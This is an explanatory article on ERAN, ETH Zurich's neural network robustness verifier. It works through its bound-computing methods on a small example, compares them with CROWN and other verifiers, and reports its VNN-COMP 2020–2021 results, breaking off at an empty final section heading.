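# ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks: how it works, its competition record and how it compares with other verifiers

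## The verification problem and the bounds ERAN computes

ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks, is an open-source program that tries to prove that a neural network's answer cannot change when its input changes within stated limits. Researchers at ETH Zurich built it from methods they published between 2018 and 2022. Programs like ERAN, called verifiers, take a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and try to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set.

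Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, sometimes invisibly to a human, so that the network misclassifies them. Testing can find adversarial examples, but it cannot show that none exist, because there are too many altered inputs to try. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker who can choose between just two values for each pixel has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images. A verifier therefore has to reason about the whole set of altered inputs at once.

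### Local robustness and why it is hard to prove

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines the general verification problem in terms of an input set φ and an output set ψ, both fixed by the user. The verifier must either prove that the network's output N(x) lies in ψ for every x in φ, or produce an x in φ for which N(x) lies outside ψ.

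Local robustness is the most common special case. An image classifier computes one score per class and answers with the class that scores highest. Let x be an image of class t, and let ε be the largest change that the attacker may make to any one pixel. The network is locally robust at x if

N(x′)ₜ > N(x′)ᵢ for every other class i and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the permitted inputs fill a box around x. To establish the property, a verifier computes a lower bound on each difference N(x′)ₜ − N(x′)ᵢ over the whole box and checks that every bound is positive. The guarantee covers only that box. A method that "verifies 79%" of a test set has found such a proof for 79% of the images it tried, each with its own box.

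A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Complete verification takes a lot of computation because of the activation functions. A typical network alternates affine steps, which compute weighted sums plus constants (convolutions are of this type), with activation steps, which apply a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, usually the ReLU, max(0, x). If a verifier can show that x is never negative on the input set, it can replace the ReLU by x, and if x is never positive, by 0. Both replacements are exact. If x can take both signs, the verifier must consider two cases, and n such neurons give up to 2ⁿ combinations. In the slides *Safe and Robust Deep Learning*, Singh, ERAN's main early developer, gives this exponential growth as the reason complete verification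 with solvers often does not scale. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, add that finding the smallest change that fools a ReLU network is NP-complete. They cite Reluplex, an early complete verifier, which could need several hours for one input to a network of 300 neurons.

ERAN's basic methods give up completeness for speed by using abstract interpretation, a framework that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary computer programs. The analyser encloses the set of possible values in a simple shape. For each operation in turn, it then computes a new shape that contains everything the operation could produce. An abstract domain is a family of these shapes, such as boxes. Because the final shape contains all the true outputs, any property that holds for the whole shape also holds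 for the network. The shape usually also contains values that the network never produces, so a failed proof is inconclusive because the violation may occur only among those values.

### ERAN, AI2 and ELINA

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) brought abstract interpretation to neural networks in *AI2*. Several of them, including Martin Vechev, later worked on ERAN with Markus Püschel. AI2 used zonotopes but handled the ReLU with a general-purpose operation that was slow and lost a lot of precision. Later in 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. DeepZ also uses zonotopes, but it replaces that operation with rules designed for the ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activation functions. The project's repository, ETH Zurich's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, now describes AI2 as subsumed by ERAN and recommends ERAN as the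 baseline instead.

ERAN has a Python front end, but the numerical work runs in ELINA, the group's library of abstract domains, whose C code contains the rules for each type of layer. DeepZ and DeepPoly are the two basic analyses, and the others build on them. RefineZono, k-ReLU and PRIMA tighten the bounds but require more computation, and GPUPoly runs DeepPoly on graphics processors.

The user gives ERAN a network file, a dataset, a value of ε and the name of the domain. ERAN also accepts other input sets, such as rotations of an image, or the published safety properties of ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. It first runs the network on the unaltered image and reports an error if the classification is already wrong. Otherwise it prints one of three answers:

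- "Verified safe": ERAN has proved the property.
- "Verified unsafe": ERAN has found a concrete adversarial example, which it prints along with the wrong label.
- "Failed": ERAN has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

In an optional complete mode, ERAN passes the bounds to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These programs can represent a ReLU network exactly.

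Floating-point rounding can make a bound that is correct on paper slightly too tight, which would invalidate the proof. DeepZ and DeepPoly guard against this by storing each coefficient as a small interval, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up. According to ETH Zurich, ERAN is sound under floating-point arithmetic except for the external solver that some of the refined analyses call.

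### Intervals and DeepZ on a small example

A network with two inputs is enough to show how the methods differ. It is the first part of the running example in the DeepPoly paper, with shorter names:

x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1]
a = x₁ + x₂
b = x₁ − x₂
y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

The true range of y is [0, 2]. If a and b are both positive, then y = a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y = 0.

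The simplest domain keeps an interval for each neuron. Adding the extremes puts both a and b in [−2, 2]. Each ReLU then lies in [0, 2], so y lies in [0, 4]. This upper bound is twice the true maximum because intervals cannot record that a and b depend on the same inputs. a reaches 2 only when x₁ = x₂ = 1, where b is 0.

DeepZ keeps track of such dependence. It writes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of noise terms, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which ranges over [−1, 1] (the numbered terms are unrelated to the radius ε). Different neurons can share noise terms, and a set of neurons described in this way forms a zonotope. Affine steps are exact, because a weighted sum of such expressions is another one. In the example x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, hence

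a = ε₁ + ε₂
b = ε₁ − ε₂.

The ReLU needs an approximation whenever its input range [l, u] has 0 in its interior. DeepZ then replaces ReLU(x) by

λx + μ + με′, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where ε′ is a new noise term in [−1, 1]. As ε′ varies, this expression sweeps out a parallelogram between the lines λx and λx + 2μ, and the graph of the ReLU lies inside it. A set of linear constraints that encloses an activation function's graph is called a relaxation. In the DeepZ paper Singh and colleagues derive the slope by minimizing area. For slopes below u/(u − l) the smallest sound parallelogram has area (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. Above that value the area is −λl(u − l), which grows with λ. The two expressions meet at λ = u/(u − l), and this is the minimum.

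For both neurons in the example l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 2/4 = 0.5 and μ = 4/8 = 0.5. This gives

ReLU(a) → 0.5(ε₁ + ε₂) + 0.5 + 0.5ε₃
ReLU(b) → 0.5(ε₁ − ε₂) + 0.5 + 0.5ε₄
y → 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄.

The ε₂ terms cancel. The remaining terms can move y away from 1 by at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so DeepZ puts y in [−1, 3]. The upper bound improves from 4 to 3, but the lower bound worsens to −1, even though a sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative. This happens because the lower edge of the parallelogram, 0.5x, is negative whenever x is.

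### DeepPoly

DeepPoly frees the lower edge from the slope of the upper one. For every neuron it stores one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, together with a plain interval [l, u]. Affine steps are again exact, with the lower and upper expressions equal. For a ReLU whose input can take both signs the upper bound is

ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

the straight line through the endpoints of the graph and the same upper edge as in DeepZ. Two lower bounds suggest themselves, ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) ≥ x. Keeping both would give the tightest convex shape, a triangle, but the number of constraints would explode. In the example, two choices for ReLU(a) and two for ReLU(b) already produce four lower bounds on y, and with p positive terms in a sum there would be 2ᵖ. DeepPoly therefore keeps one of them, whichever leaves the smaller area. The area is u(u − l)/2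 with the lower bound 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with the lower bound x. It follows that DeepPoly picks 0 when u ≤ −l and x otherwise.

In the example u = −l = 2. Both areas equal 4, and at a tie DeepPoly takes 0:

0 ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ 0.5a + 1
0 ≤ ReLU(b) ≤ 0.5b + 1.

Plugging the intervals of the two ReLUs into y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) at this point would only reproduce [0, 4]. DeepPoly instead substitutes the linear bounds backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain:

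y ≤ (0.5a + 1) + (0.5b + 1) = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3
y ≥ 0 + 0 = 0.

So y lies in [0, 3]. In general, an upper bound comes from replacing each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper expression and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower expression. For a lower bound, the roles swap.

| Method | Range for y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] |
| DeepZ | [−1, 3] |
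| DeepPoly | [0, 3] |
| True range | [0, 2] |

The remaining gap between 3 and 2 arises because DeepPoly relaxes the two neurons separately. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for instance, a and b both equal 1, so each ReLU outputs 1, but each upper line allows 1.5. A different upper line would not reduce the gap, because 0.5x + 1 is already the lowest straight line that stays above the graph of a single ReLU with input range [−2, 2].

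The full network in the DeepPoly paper shows how such bounds turn into a robustness proof. It has a second hidden layer, which applies ReLUs to y and to z = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), and two output scores:

s₁ = ReLU(y) + ReLU(z) + 1
s₂ = ReLU(z).

The goal is to prove s₁ > s₂ on the whole input square. DeepPoly bounds s₁ by [1, 5.5] and s₂ by [0, 2], but comparing these ranges only gives s₁ − s₂ ≥ −1, which is too weak to prove this. If DeepPoly instead treats the difference as an extra neuron and substitutes backwards, ReLU(z) cancels before it is approximated. The difference is then ReLU(y) + 1, which lies in [1, 4], so the property holds.

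Substitution is also the main bottleneck of the analysis, according to the ETH group's *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020). For one neuron in a network with L layers of at most n neurons, it takes on the order of n²L operations, whereas the ReLU step takes constant time.

### The equivalence with CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues independently developed essentially the same bound in CROWN, which appeared at the end of 2018, a few weeks before DeepPoly. CROWN grew out of work on linear bounds for networks rather than program analysis. It uses the same upper line for the ReLU, the same choice between 0 and x by area, and the same backward pass through the layers. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) calls the two methods "mathematically identical". Similarly, DeepZ is as precise on fully connected ReLU networks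 as Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, and both force the upper and lower lines to share a slope. Zhang and colleagues found that dropping this restriction raised the perturbation size they could certify by up to 26%.

As published, the two rules differ at an exact tie, where CROWN takes the lower bound x. In the example, this would give y ≥ a + b = 2x₁ ≥ −2, so the range would be [−2, 3]. Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, whose weights are seldom whole numbers, but the example shows how much the choice of lower line can affect the output bound. Choosing the smaller area at each neuron is a heuristic and doesn't guarantee a tighter bound at the output.

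### DeepZ and DeepPoly on trained networks

DeepPoly clearly performed best in Singh and colleagues' experiments on fully connected networks. On MNIST with ε = 0.01, it verified 69% of the images on a nine-layer network, compared with 46% for DeepZ, and 79% on a larger four-layer network, compared with 58% for DeepZ. It was also up to 4 times faster on the first network and up to 2.5 times faster on the second. The gap in verified images was widest for smooth activation functions. On a tanh network with ε = 0.015, DeepPoly verified 94% of the images and DeepZ verified 1%.

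Results on large convolutional networks are more mixed. ERAN's repository compares the two methods on networks trained with DiffAI, a training procedure from the same group that uses abstract domains to make networks easier to verify.

| Dataset and network | ε | DeepZ verified | DeepPoly verified | DeepZ average time | DeepPoly average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
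| MNIST ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

These percentages cover the correctly classified images among the first 100 of each test set, so DeepZ's one-point lead on ConvBig at ε = 0.2 is about one image. DeepZ also verified slightly more images on a smaller convolutional network trained with DiffAI up to ε = 0.10, but it fell behind, 53% to 70%, at ε = 0.12.

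This is possible because neither shape contains the other. DeepPoly's lower bound of 0 is tighter than DeepZ's λx where x is negative and looser where x is positive. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that, for most pairs of relaxations, the claim that one is tighter holds empirically but is not a theorem. They measured tightness on a normally trained MNIST network as the area under the curve of verified images against ε, and obtained 0.73 for intervals, 3.00 for DeepZ and 3.36 for DeepPoly. Training may also matter, because DiffAI uses zonotopes, which could favour DeepZ on the networks in the table. Singh and colleagues did not test that explanation.

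According to Singh and colleagues, DeepPoly takes longer because it exploits zero coefficients less effectively than the zonotope representation does. Most coefficients in a convolutional neuron's expression are zero, since the neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. On MNIST ConvBig at ε = 0.3, DeepPoly gained the six additional percentage points but took 88 seconds per image instead of 17.

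## How ERAN tightens its bounds and runs them on larger networks

In the example, DeepZ and DeepPoly both gave y an upper bound of 3, although its true maximum is 2. Errors like this build up through a network, because a loose range at one layer makes the relaxations at the next layer looser. RefineZono, k-ReLU and PRIMA use a solver to recover part of the lost precision.

### RefineZono

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, introduced RefineZono, which uses a solver to narrow the ranges that DeepZ computes. The solver receives the network as a list of constraints. Affine layers become equations. For a ReLU y = max(0, x) with input range [l, u], an encoding by Tjeng and colleagues adds a variable z that records which case applies:

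y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz, y ≤ x − l(1 − z).

Setting z = 1 forces y = x, and setting z = 0 forces y = 0. If z must be 0 or 1, the encoding is exact and the problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). If z can take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program (LP), which is much faster to solve but allows every point in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and its upper line.

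For y in the example, DeepZ gave the range [−1, 3]. An LP narrows this to [0, 3], and a MILP finds the true range, [0, 2]. Even the LP result helps at the next layer, because ReLU(y) equals y once the lower bound is 0, whereas DeepZ would have to approximate ReLU(y) on [−1, 3]. When a refined range still contains both negative and positive values, its smaller width still shrinks DeepZ's parallelogram.

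RefineZono works through the network one layer at a time. DeepZ supplies a range for each neuron, the solver minimizes and maximizes the neurons chosen for refinement, and the analysis continues from the narrower ranges. MILPs take longer to solve in deeper layers because the MILP for a neuron contains every undecided ReLU in the layers before it, and each can double the number of cases. RefineZono therefore uses MILPs in the early layers and LPs in later ones. On the fully connected MNIST networks, Singh and colleagues used MILPs for layers 2 to 4 and gave the solver about one second per problem. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a valid but looser bound.

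RefineZono ranks the neurons by the width of their range and by the total size of their outgoing weights, and refines those with the best combined rank. The ranking seems to matter only a little. When the researchers reversed it on a nine-layer network, RefineZono verified two fewer of the 100 test images.

RefineZono verified 67% of the images on the normally trained MNIST 6×100 network at ε = 0.02, compared with 47% for DeepPoly and 31% for DeepZ. But it took 194 seconds per image, while the other two took less than a second. On the larger 9×200 network, it verified 38%, compared with 30% for DeepPoly, and took 826 seconds. It beat DeepPoly on six of the ten networks in this comparison.

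### The limit of single-neuron constraints and k-ReLU

The LP in the example stops at 3 for the same reason as DeepPoly, which is that no single-neuron relaxation is tighter than the triangle. Researchers call this limit the convex barrier. Because of it, no set of single-neuron constraints can prove y < 2.5 in the example, although the property is true.

Single-neuron constraints miss the fact that a and b cannot both be large. Since a + b = 2x₁ and a − b = 2x₂, and since |a| + |b| is the larger of |a + b| and |a − b|,

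|a| + |b| ≤ 2.

The possible pairs (a, b) thus fill a diamond, while the separate ranges allow the whole square around it. Writing ReLU(a) as (a + |a|)/2, and ReLU(b) likewise, gives

ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) = (a + b)/2 + (|a| + |b|)/2 ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1.

The right-hand side is x₁ + 1, so y is at most 2 and the property holds. The single-neuron constraints only gave y ≤ x₁ + 2.

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, use the same a and b to introduce k-ReLU, a method for finding such constraints automatically. The ideal relaxation would cover a whole layer at once, but with n undecided neurons it would have to combine 2ⁿ cases. k-ReLU divides the layer into blocks of k neurons and handles each block separately:

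1. DeepPoly bounds every sum of the block's inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3ᵏ − 1 constraints. For a and b there are eight, and together they describe the diamond.
2. k-ReLU splits this region into 2ᵏ cases by the signs of the inputs. Within each case, every ReLU is exactly 0 or x.
3. It computes the convex hull of all the cases, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them, and passes the hull's constraints to an LP solver.

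The effect grows quickly in a deep network. On the 9×200 network with ε = 0.015, Singh and colleagues found that the volume of the box around the possible outputs fell from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with single-neuron constraints to 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with triples. In their tests on ConvSmall, a convolutional MNIST network, the same verifier verified 35 of 100 images with joint constraints and 20 without.

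The bottleneck is computing the exact convex hull. This can take several minutes for a block of four neurons, so k-ReLU can use only a few blocks, most of which don't overlap. It therefore misses any dependence between neurons in different blocks.

### PRIMA

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022) replaced the exact hull with a fast approximation and used the time saved to cover many more groups. For a ReLU network, PRIMA sorts a layer's undecided neurons by the size of their single-neuron relaxation and divides them into sets, usually of 100. From each set it draws many groups of three, chosen so that any two groups share at most one neuron. The overlap lets constraints from different groups reinforce each other. PRIMA then encloses each group's inputs as k-ReLU does, using 26 constraints for three neurons.

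The next step, the Split-Bound-Lift Method, can be followed on the example. The group is a and b, and its enclosure is the diamond. Let p = ReLU(a) and q = ReLU(b). PRIMA splits the diamond along a = 0 and b = 0 into four triangles and then adds one output at a time. On the half where a ≤ 0, q equals b in one triangle and 0 in the other. The hull of these two pieces has the upper face

q ≤ 1 + a/2 + b/2.

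On the half where a ≥ 0, the corresponding face is

q ≤ 1 − a/2 + b/2.

Now PRIMA adds p, which is 0 on the first half and a on the second. Adding p to both sides turns both inequalities into

p + q ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2,

so this holds on the whole diamond. It is the joint constraint from before. Adding the outputs one by one keeps most of the hull computations in few dimensions, where they are cheaper and more accurate.

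PRIMA computes the hulls with the Partial Double Description Method. A polyhedron can be described by its constraints or by its corners, and converting one description into the other is the slow part. Exact methods add constraints one at a time and update all the corners after each, so the number of corners can grow exponentially. PRIMA first moves to a dual description, where computing a hull becomes computing an intersection. It then adds all the constraints in one step and keeps only the corners this finds. It can miss some, which makes the intersection too small. Translating back then gives a hull that is too large, so the result is still sound. The method runs in polynomial time and is exact in up to three dimensions.

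Müller and colleagues compared exact and approximate hulls for about 360 groups of three neurons from the verification of one MNIST image. The approximate hulls were on average about 5% larger in volume than the exact ones, while single-neuron constraints gave volumes four times as large. PRIMA computed the approximate hulls about 200 times faster and described them with 44 constraints on average instead of 156. Fewer constraints also make the final LP easier to solve. This LP contains the affine layers, the triangles and the constraints from all groups, and it minimizes the difference between the correct class's score and each other score.

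Joint constraints work better combined with narrower neuron ranges than alone. The researchers tested this on the first 100 MNIST images with the 6×100 network at ε = 0.026. The network classified 99 of the images correctly, and attacks had already found adversarial examples for nine of those, so at most 90 could be proved robust.

| Neuron ranges and encoding | Single-neuron constraints | With PRIMA's joint constraints |
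|---|---|---|
| Ranges from DeepPoly | 21 | 28 |
| Ranges narrowed with LPs | 27 | 45 |
| Also a MILP for the second layer's ranges | not tested | 54 |
| Also an exact encoding of the last two layers | not tested | 60 |

Groups of four, or groups with more overlap, did not raise the count above 28. Joint constraints added 7 images with DeepPoly's ranges and 18 with the narrowed ranges, presumably because narrower ranges give each group a tighter enclosure to start from.

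PRIMA also extends joint constraints to the sigmoid and tanh functions, which k-ReLU cannot handle. These functions are curved, so splitting the input range doesn't produce exact cases. PRIMA splits the range at the point that gives the smallest enclosed area, bounds each part between two straight lines taken from DeepPoly, and proceeds as before. Computing an exact hull here would take minutes per group, while PRIMA takes about 10 milliseconds. On eight MNIST networks, PRIMA verified 14 to 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly. The largest gain was on a nine-layer tanh network at ε = 0.006, where the count rose from 18 to 52 and the average time from 0.4 to 186 seconds.

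### GPUPoly

All the refinements built on DeepPoly need its bounds first, and on a large network even these can take minutes per image. GPUPoly computes the same bounds on a graphics processor. It relies on the fact that DeepPoly's backward substitution is a matrix multiplication. Each row of a matrix Mᵏ holds the coefficients of one neuron's bound in terms of layer k, and a matrix Fᵏ expresses layer k in terms of layer k − 1. One substitution step for all the rows is then

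Mᵏ⁻¹ = MᵏFᵏ.

In the example, the upper bound on y has coefficients (0.5, 0.5) for a and b. Multiplying this row by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ in the bound y ≤ x₁ + 2. The rows for different bounds don't depend on each other, so the processor can compute them in parallel.

In convolutional networks most entries of these matrices are zero, and standard GPU libraries would run out of memory storing them. GPUPoly works out in advance which neurons can appear in each bound. Substituting back through a convolution with filter width f and stride s turns a patch W neurons wide into one (W − 1)s + f wide in the layer before. With stride 1, going back from a single neuron through a filter of width 3 and then one of width 2 gives patches 3 and then 4 neurons wide. GPUPoly stores only these patches, as small dense matrices. It also stops substituting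 for a neuron once the neuron's range no longer includes both signs, because GPUPoly can then represent the ReLU exactly and a tighter range would not help.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* compares the median times per image with those of the parallel CPU version of DeepPoly, which verifies the same images:

| Network | Training | Neurons | DeepPoly on CPU | GPUPoly | Speedup |
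|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500 | normal | 3,010 | 8.3 s | 9.1 ms | about 900 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | normal | 88,000 | 271 s | 266 ms | about 1,000 |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 48,000 | 12 s | 0.54 ms | about 22,000 |
| CIFAR10 ConvLarge | DiffAI | 230,000 | 309 s | 4.5 ms | about 68,000 |

The largest speedups are on networks trained with DiffAI. One of them, ConvLarge, has more than twice as many neurons as the normally trained ConvSuper but takes about a sixtieth of the time. Early stopping probably explains much of this, because DiffAI training leaves fewer neurons with an undecided sign. The largest network in the experiments, a residual network with 34 layers and 967,000 neurons, was also trained with DiffAI, and GPUPoly took about 34.5 milliseconds to prove robustness for an image.

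CROWN-IBP, another GPU method, was even faster but had looser bounds. On ConvSuper, it took 0.3 milliseconds and verified none of the 9,901 correctly classified images at ε = 8/255, while GPUPoly verified 8,885.

### The methods in combination

ERAN runs these methods from fastest to slowest and stops at the first definite answer. An attack can search for an adversarial example first, since finding one disproves robustness, but ERAN's standard command runs this search only after a proof has failed. To prove robustness, ERAN starts with DeepPoly or GPUPoly. If that fails, PRIMA adds joint constraints and solves the LP. If that also fails, ERAN narrows individual neuron ranges with further LPs and MILPs, or switches to a partial MILP, which encodes neurons in the last one or two layers exactly and relaxes the rest.

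The ETH Zurich SRI Lab, which maintains ERAN, recommends narrowing neuron ranges for fully connected networks, with a limit of 10 seconds per problem. For convolutional networks it recommends the partial MILP, with at most 100 exactly encoded neurons and a limit of 250 seconds. Convolutional layers have too many undecided neurons for ERAN to narrow their ranges one by one.

The table below shows how many of the first 1,000 images in each test set the successive methods verified on three networks, with average times in brackets. The ceiling is the number of correctly classified images for which attacks found no adversarial example, so no sound verifier could exceed it.

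| | MNIST 6×100, ε = 0.026 | MNIST ConvSmall, ε = 0.12 | CIFAR10 ResNet, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.3 s) | 158 (3 s) | 243 (12 s) |
| RefineZono | 312 (310 s) | 179 (707 s) | 243 (27 s) |
| k-ReLU | 441 (307 s) | 347 (477 s) | 245 (91 s) |
| PRIMA | 510 (159 s) | 640 (51 s) | 248 (1.9 s) |
| Ceiling | 842 | 733 | 248 |
| Correctly classified | 960 | 980 | 290 |

The times are only roughly comparable because they come from different machines, and PRIMA used a graphics processor for the two networks on the right. ERAN's repository lists slightly different PRIMA results for these two networks: 598 images with a ceiling of 746 for ConvSmall, and 249 with a ceiling of 253 for the ResNet, at 63.5 seconds each.

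On the 6×100 network, which Müller and colleagues call 5×100 because it has five hidden layers, PRIMA verified more than three times as many images as DeepPoly but left 332 with neither a proof nor an adversarial example. On the ResNet, which has about 107,000 neurons, roughly 200 times as many, PRIMA settled every image. The ResNet was easier to verify because it was trained to be provably robust, so strictly that it classifies only 29% of the images correctly. According to the researchers, even a MILP for the whole network would be feasible. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends at least as much on its training as on its size.

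PRIMA can also take much longer for a small gain in precision. Müller and colleagues applied it to a network of similar size that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. At ε = 2/255, GPUPoly confined the angle to a range 19.6° wide on average, in 2.4 seconds per image. PRIMA narrowed the range to 17.0° but took 240 seconds. On large networks, PRIMA spends most of its time on the LP solver, which runs on the CPU, and no longer on the joint constraints.

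In complete mode, if DeepZ or DeepPoly fails to prove the property, ERAN takes the MILP for the whole network and adds the condition that some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. If the MILP has no solution, the property holds, and any solution is a counterexample. Good initial bounds save time because they leave fewer cases to check. On a small MNIST network with layers of 50 neurons, Singh and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per image with bounds from DeepZ, 35 seconds with LPs and 123 seconds with intervals. All three versions verified 85% of the images.

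Complete mode is practical mainly for networks of a few hundred neurons, such as the ACAS Xu networks. Singh and colleagues proved property 9, one of the harder ACAS Xu properties, in 227 seconds by splitting the input region into 6,300 parts. This was more than four times faster than the best earlier verifier. For most of their larger networks, they chose values of ε at which complete verification was not feasible. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes another complete method, which uses joint constraints inside branch and bound. Branch and bound splits a problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

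## ERAN's entries in the VNN-COMP competitions

Most of the results so far come from the ETH group's own papers, for which the group chose the networks, ε values and rival methods. VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, allows a more independent comparison. Researchers from several universities have organised it every year since 2020, and ERAN entered the first two editions.

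### 2020: a trial run without a ranking

The first edition had no winner. According to Brix and colleagues, its main goal was to start defining common problems and find out what could be standardised. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) lists 18 teams, including ERAN's, that had planned to enter before the pandemic. Eight took part. Of the five benchmarks (sets of related verification problems), two used fully connected ReLU networks (ACAS Xu and MNIST), one used sigmoid and tanh networks, and two used convolutional networks. The average team entered three benchmarks.

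Each team ran its program on its own hardware and reported the results. The machines had between 4 and 40 CPUs and between 16 and 756 GB of memory, so the running times are not comparable. The details are hard to find because, according to VNN-COMP's list of past reports, the 2020 report exists only on the document-editing site Overleaf.

ERAN's recorded 2020 results cover one set of problems, which uses three convolutional CIFAR10 networks. Each network has 100 images, each with its own ε and one wrong class that the verifier has to rule out. The table compares ERAN with OVAL, a verifier from the University of Oxford, with a time limit of one hour per problem.

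| Network | ERAN: unsolved | ERAN: average time | OVAL: unsolved | OVAL: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 806 s | 16% | 662 s |
| Wide | 9% | 632 s | 6% | 280 s |
| Deep | 0% | 546 s | 1% | 95 s |

ERAN left 14 of the 300 problems unsolved and OVAL left 23, although OVAL was faster on average. Even these counts don't show which program was better, because a faster machine also solves more problems within an hour.

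### The rules in 2021

Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, describe a much more standardised contest. Twelve teams submitted programs, which all had to read the same file formats. The organisers ran them on rented Amazon cloud machines that cost about $3 an hour. Teams could choose a machine with 48 virtual CPUs and no graphics processor, or one with 8 virtual CPUs and a V100 graphics processor. ERAN's team chose the machine with the V100.

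Each team could propose one benchmark, with a total time limit of six hours, and could tune its program to every benchmark in advance. A single problem, called an instance, consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers scored each instance as follows:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct proof | 10 |
| Correct report of a violation that simple attacks miss | 10 |
| Correct report of a violation that a simple attack finds | 1 |
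| Wrong answer | −100 |
| Timeout or no answer | 0 |
| Bonus for the fastest correct answer | 2 |
| Bonus for the second fastest | 1 |

Times within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as equal, as did all times below one second, so several programs could earn the full bonus on the same instance.

On an ACAS Xu instance that VNN-COMP gives as an example, Stony Brook University's verifier nnenum proved the property in 6.4 seconds and received 12 points. Venus, from Imperial College London, took 10.5 seconds and received 11. VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN took between 41 and 65 seconds and received 10 each. ERAN reached the 116-second time limit and received no points.

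To combine the benchmarks, the organisers divided each program's points on a benchmark by the highest total for that benchmark and multiplied by 100. On ACAS Xu, nnenum led with 1,910 points, so ERAN's 1,506 gave it a score of 78.8. A negative total counted as 0. The overall score was the sum over eight benchmarks, so the maximum was 800.

This gave every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. Without a speed bonus, one more proof on ACAS Xu, which had 186 instances, would have added about 0.5 to ERAN's overall score, compared with about 6 for one more on oval21, which had 30.

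### The shared third place

α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won clearly, and VeriNet, also from Imperial College London, came second. The organisers awarded third place to both ERAN and OVAL because their order depended on how one measured a program's start-up time.

A program may need several seconds to load its libraries and reserve the graphics processor before it starts on the problem. To correct for this, the organisers ran each program on trivial networks, took the shortest time as its overhead and subtracted that from all its running times. ERAN needed 7.1 seconds to start when it used the graphics processor, but 3.7 seconds on ACAS Xu and its own team's benchmark, where it ran on the CPU alone. The original method subtracted the shorter overhead everywhere, so ERAN appeared a few seconds slower than it was on the other benchmarks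 and missed out on speed bonuses. After presenting the results, the organisers responded to feedback from the teams by calculating a second set of scores with a separate overhead for each mode.

| Verifier | Separate overheads | Single overhead |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 779.7 | 779.2 |
| VeriNet | 705.0 | 701.2 |
| ERAN | 643.4 | 581.1 |
| OVAL | 581.8 | 582.0 |
| Marabou | 339.0 | 335.3 |

With the single overhead, whether ERAN or OVAL ranked higher also depended on how the organisers judged contradictory answers, but ERAN led OVAL by more than 60 points when separate overheads were used.

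Scores that ignore speed can be calculated from the published counts. If every correct answer earns 10 points and there are no bonuses, the same normalization gives ERAN about 670 and OVAL about 594. Almost all of this lead comes from cifar10-resnet, a benchmark of residual networks that OVAL did not enter. The two programs score almost the same on the seven other scored benchmarks.

### ERAN's results by benchmark

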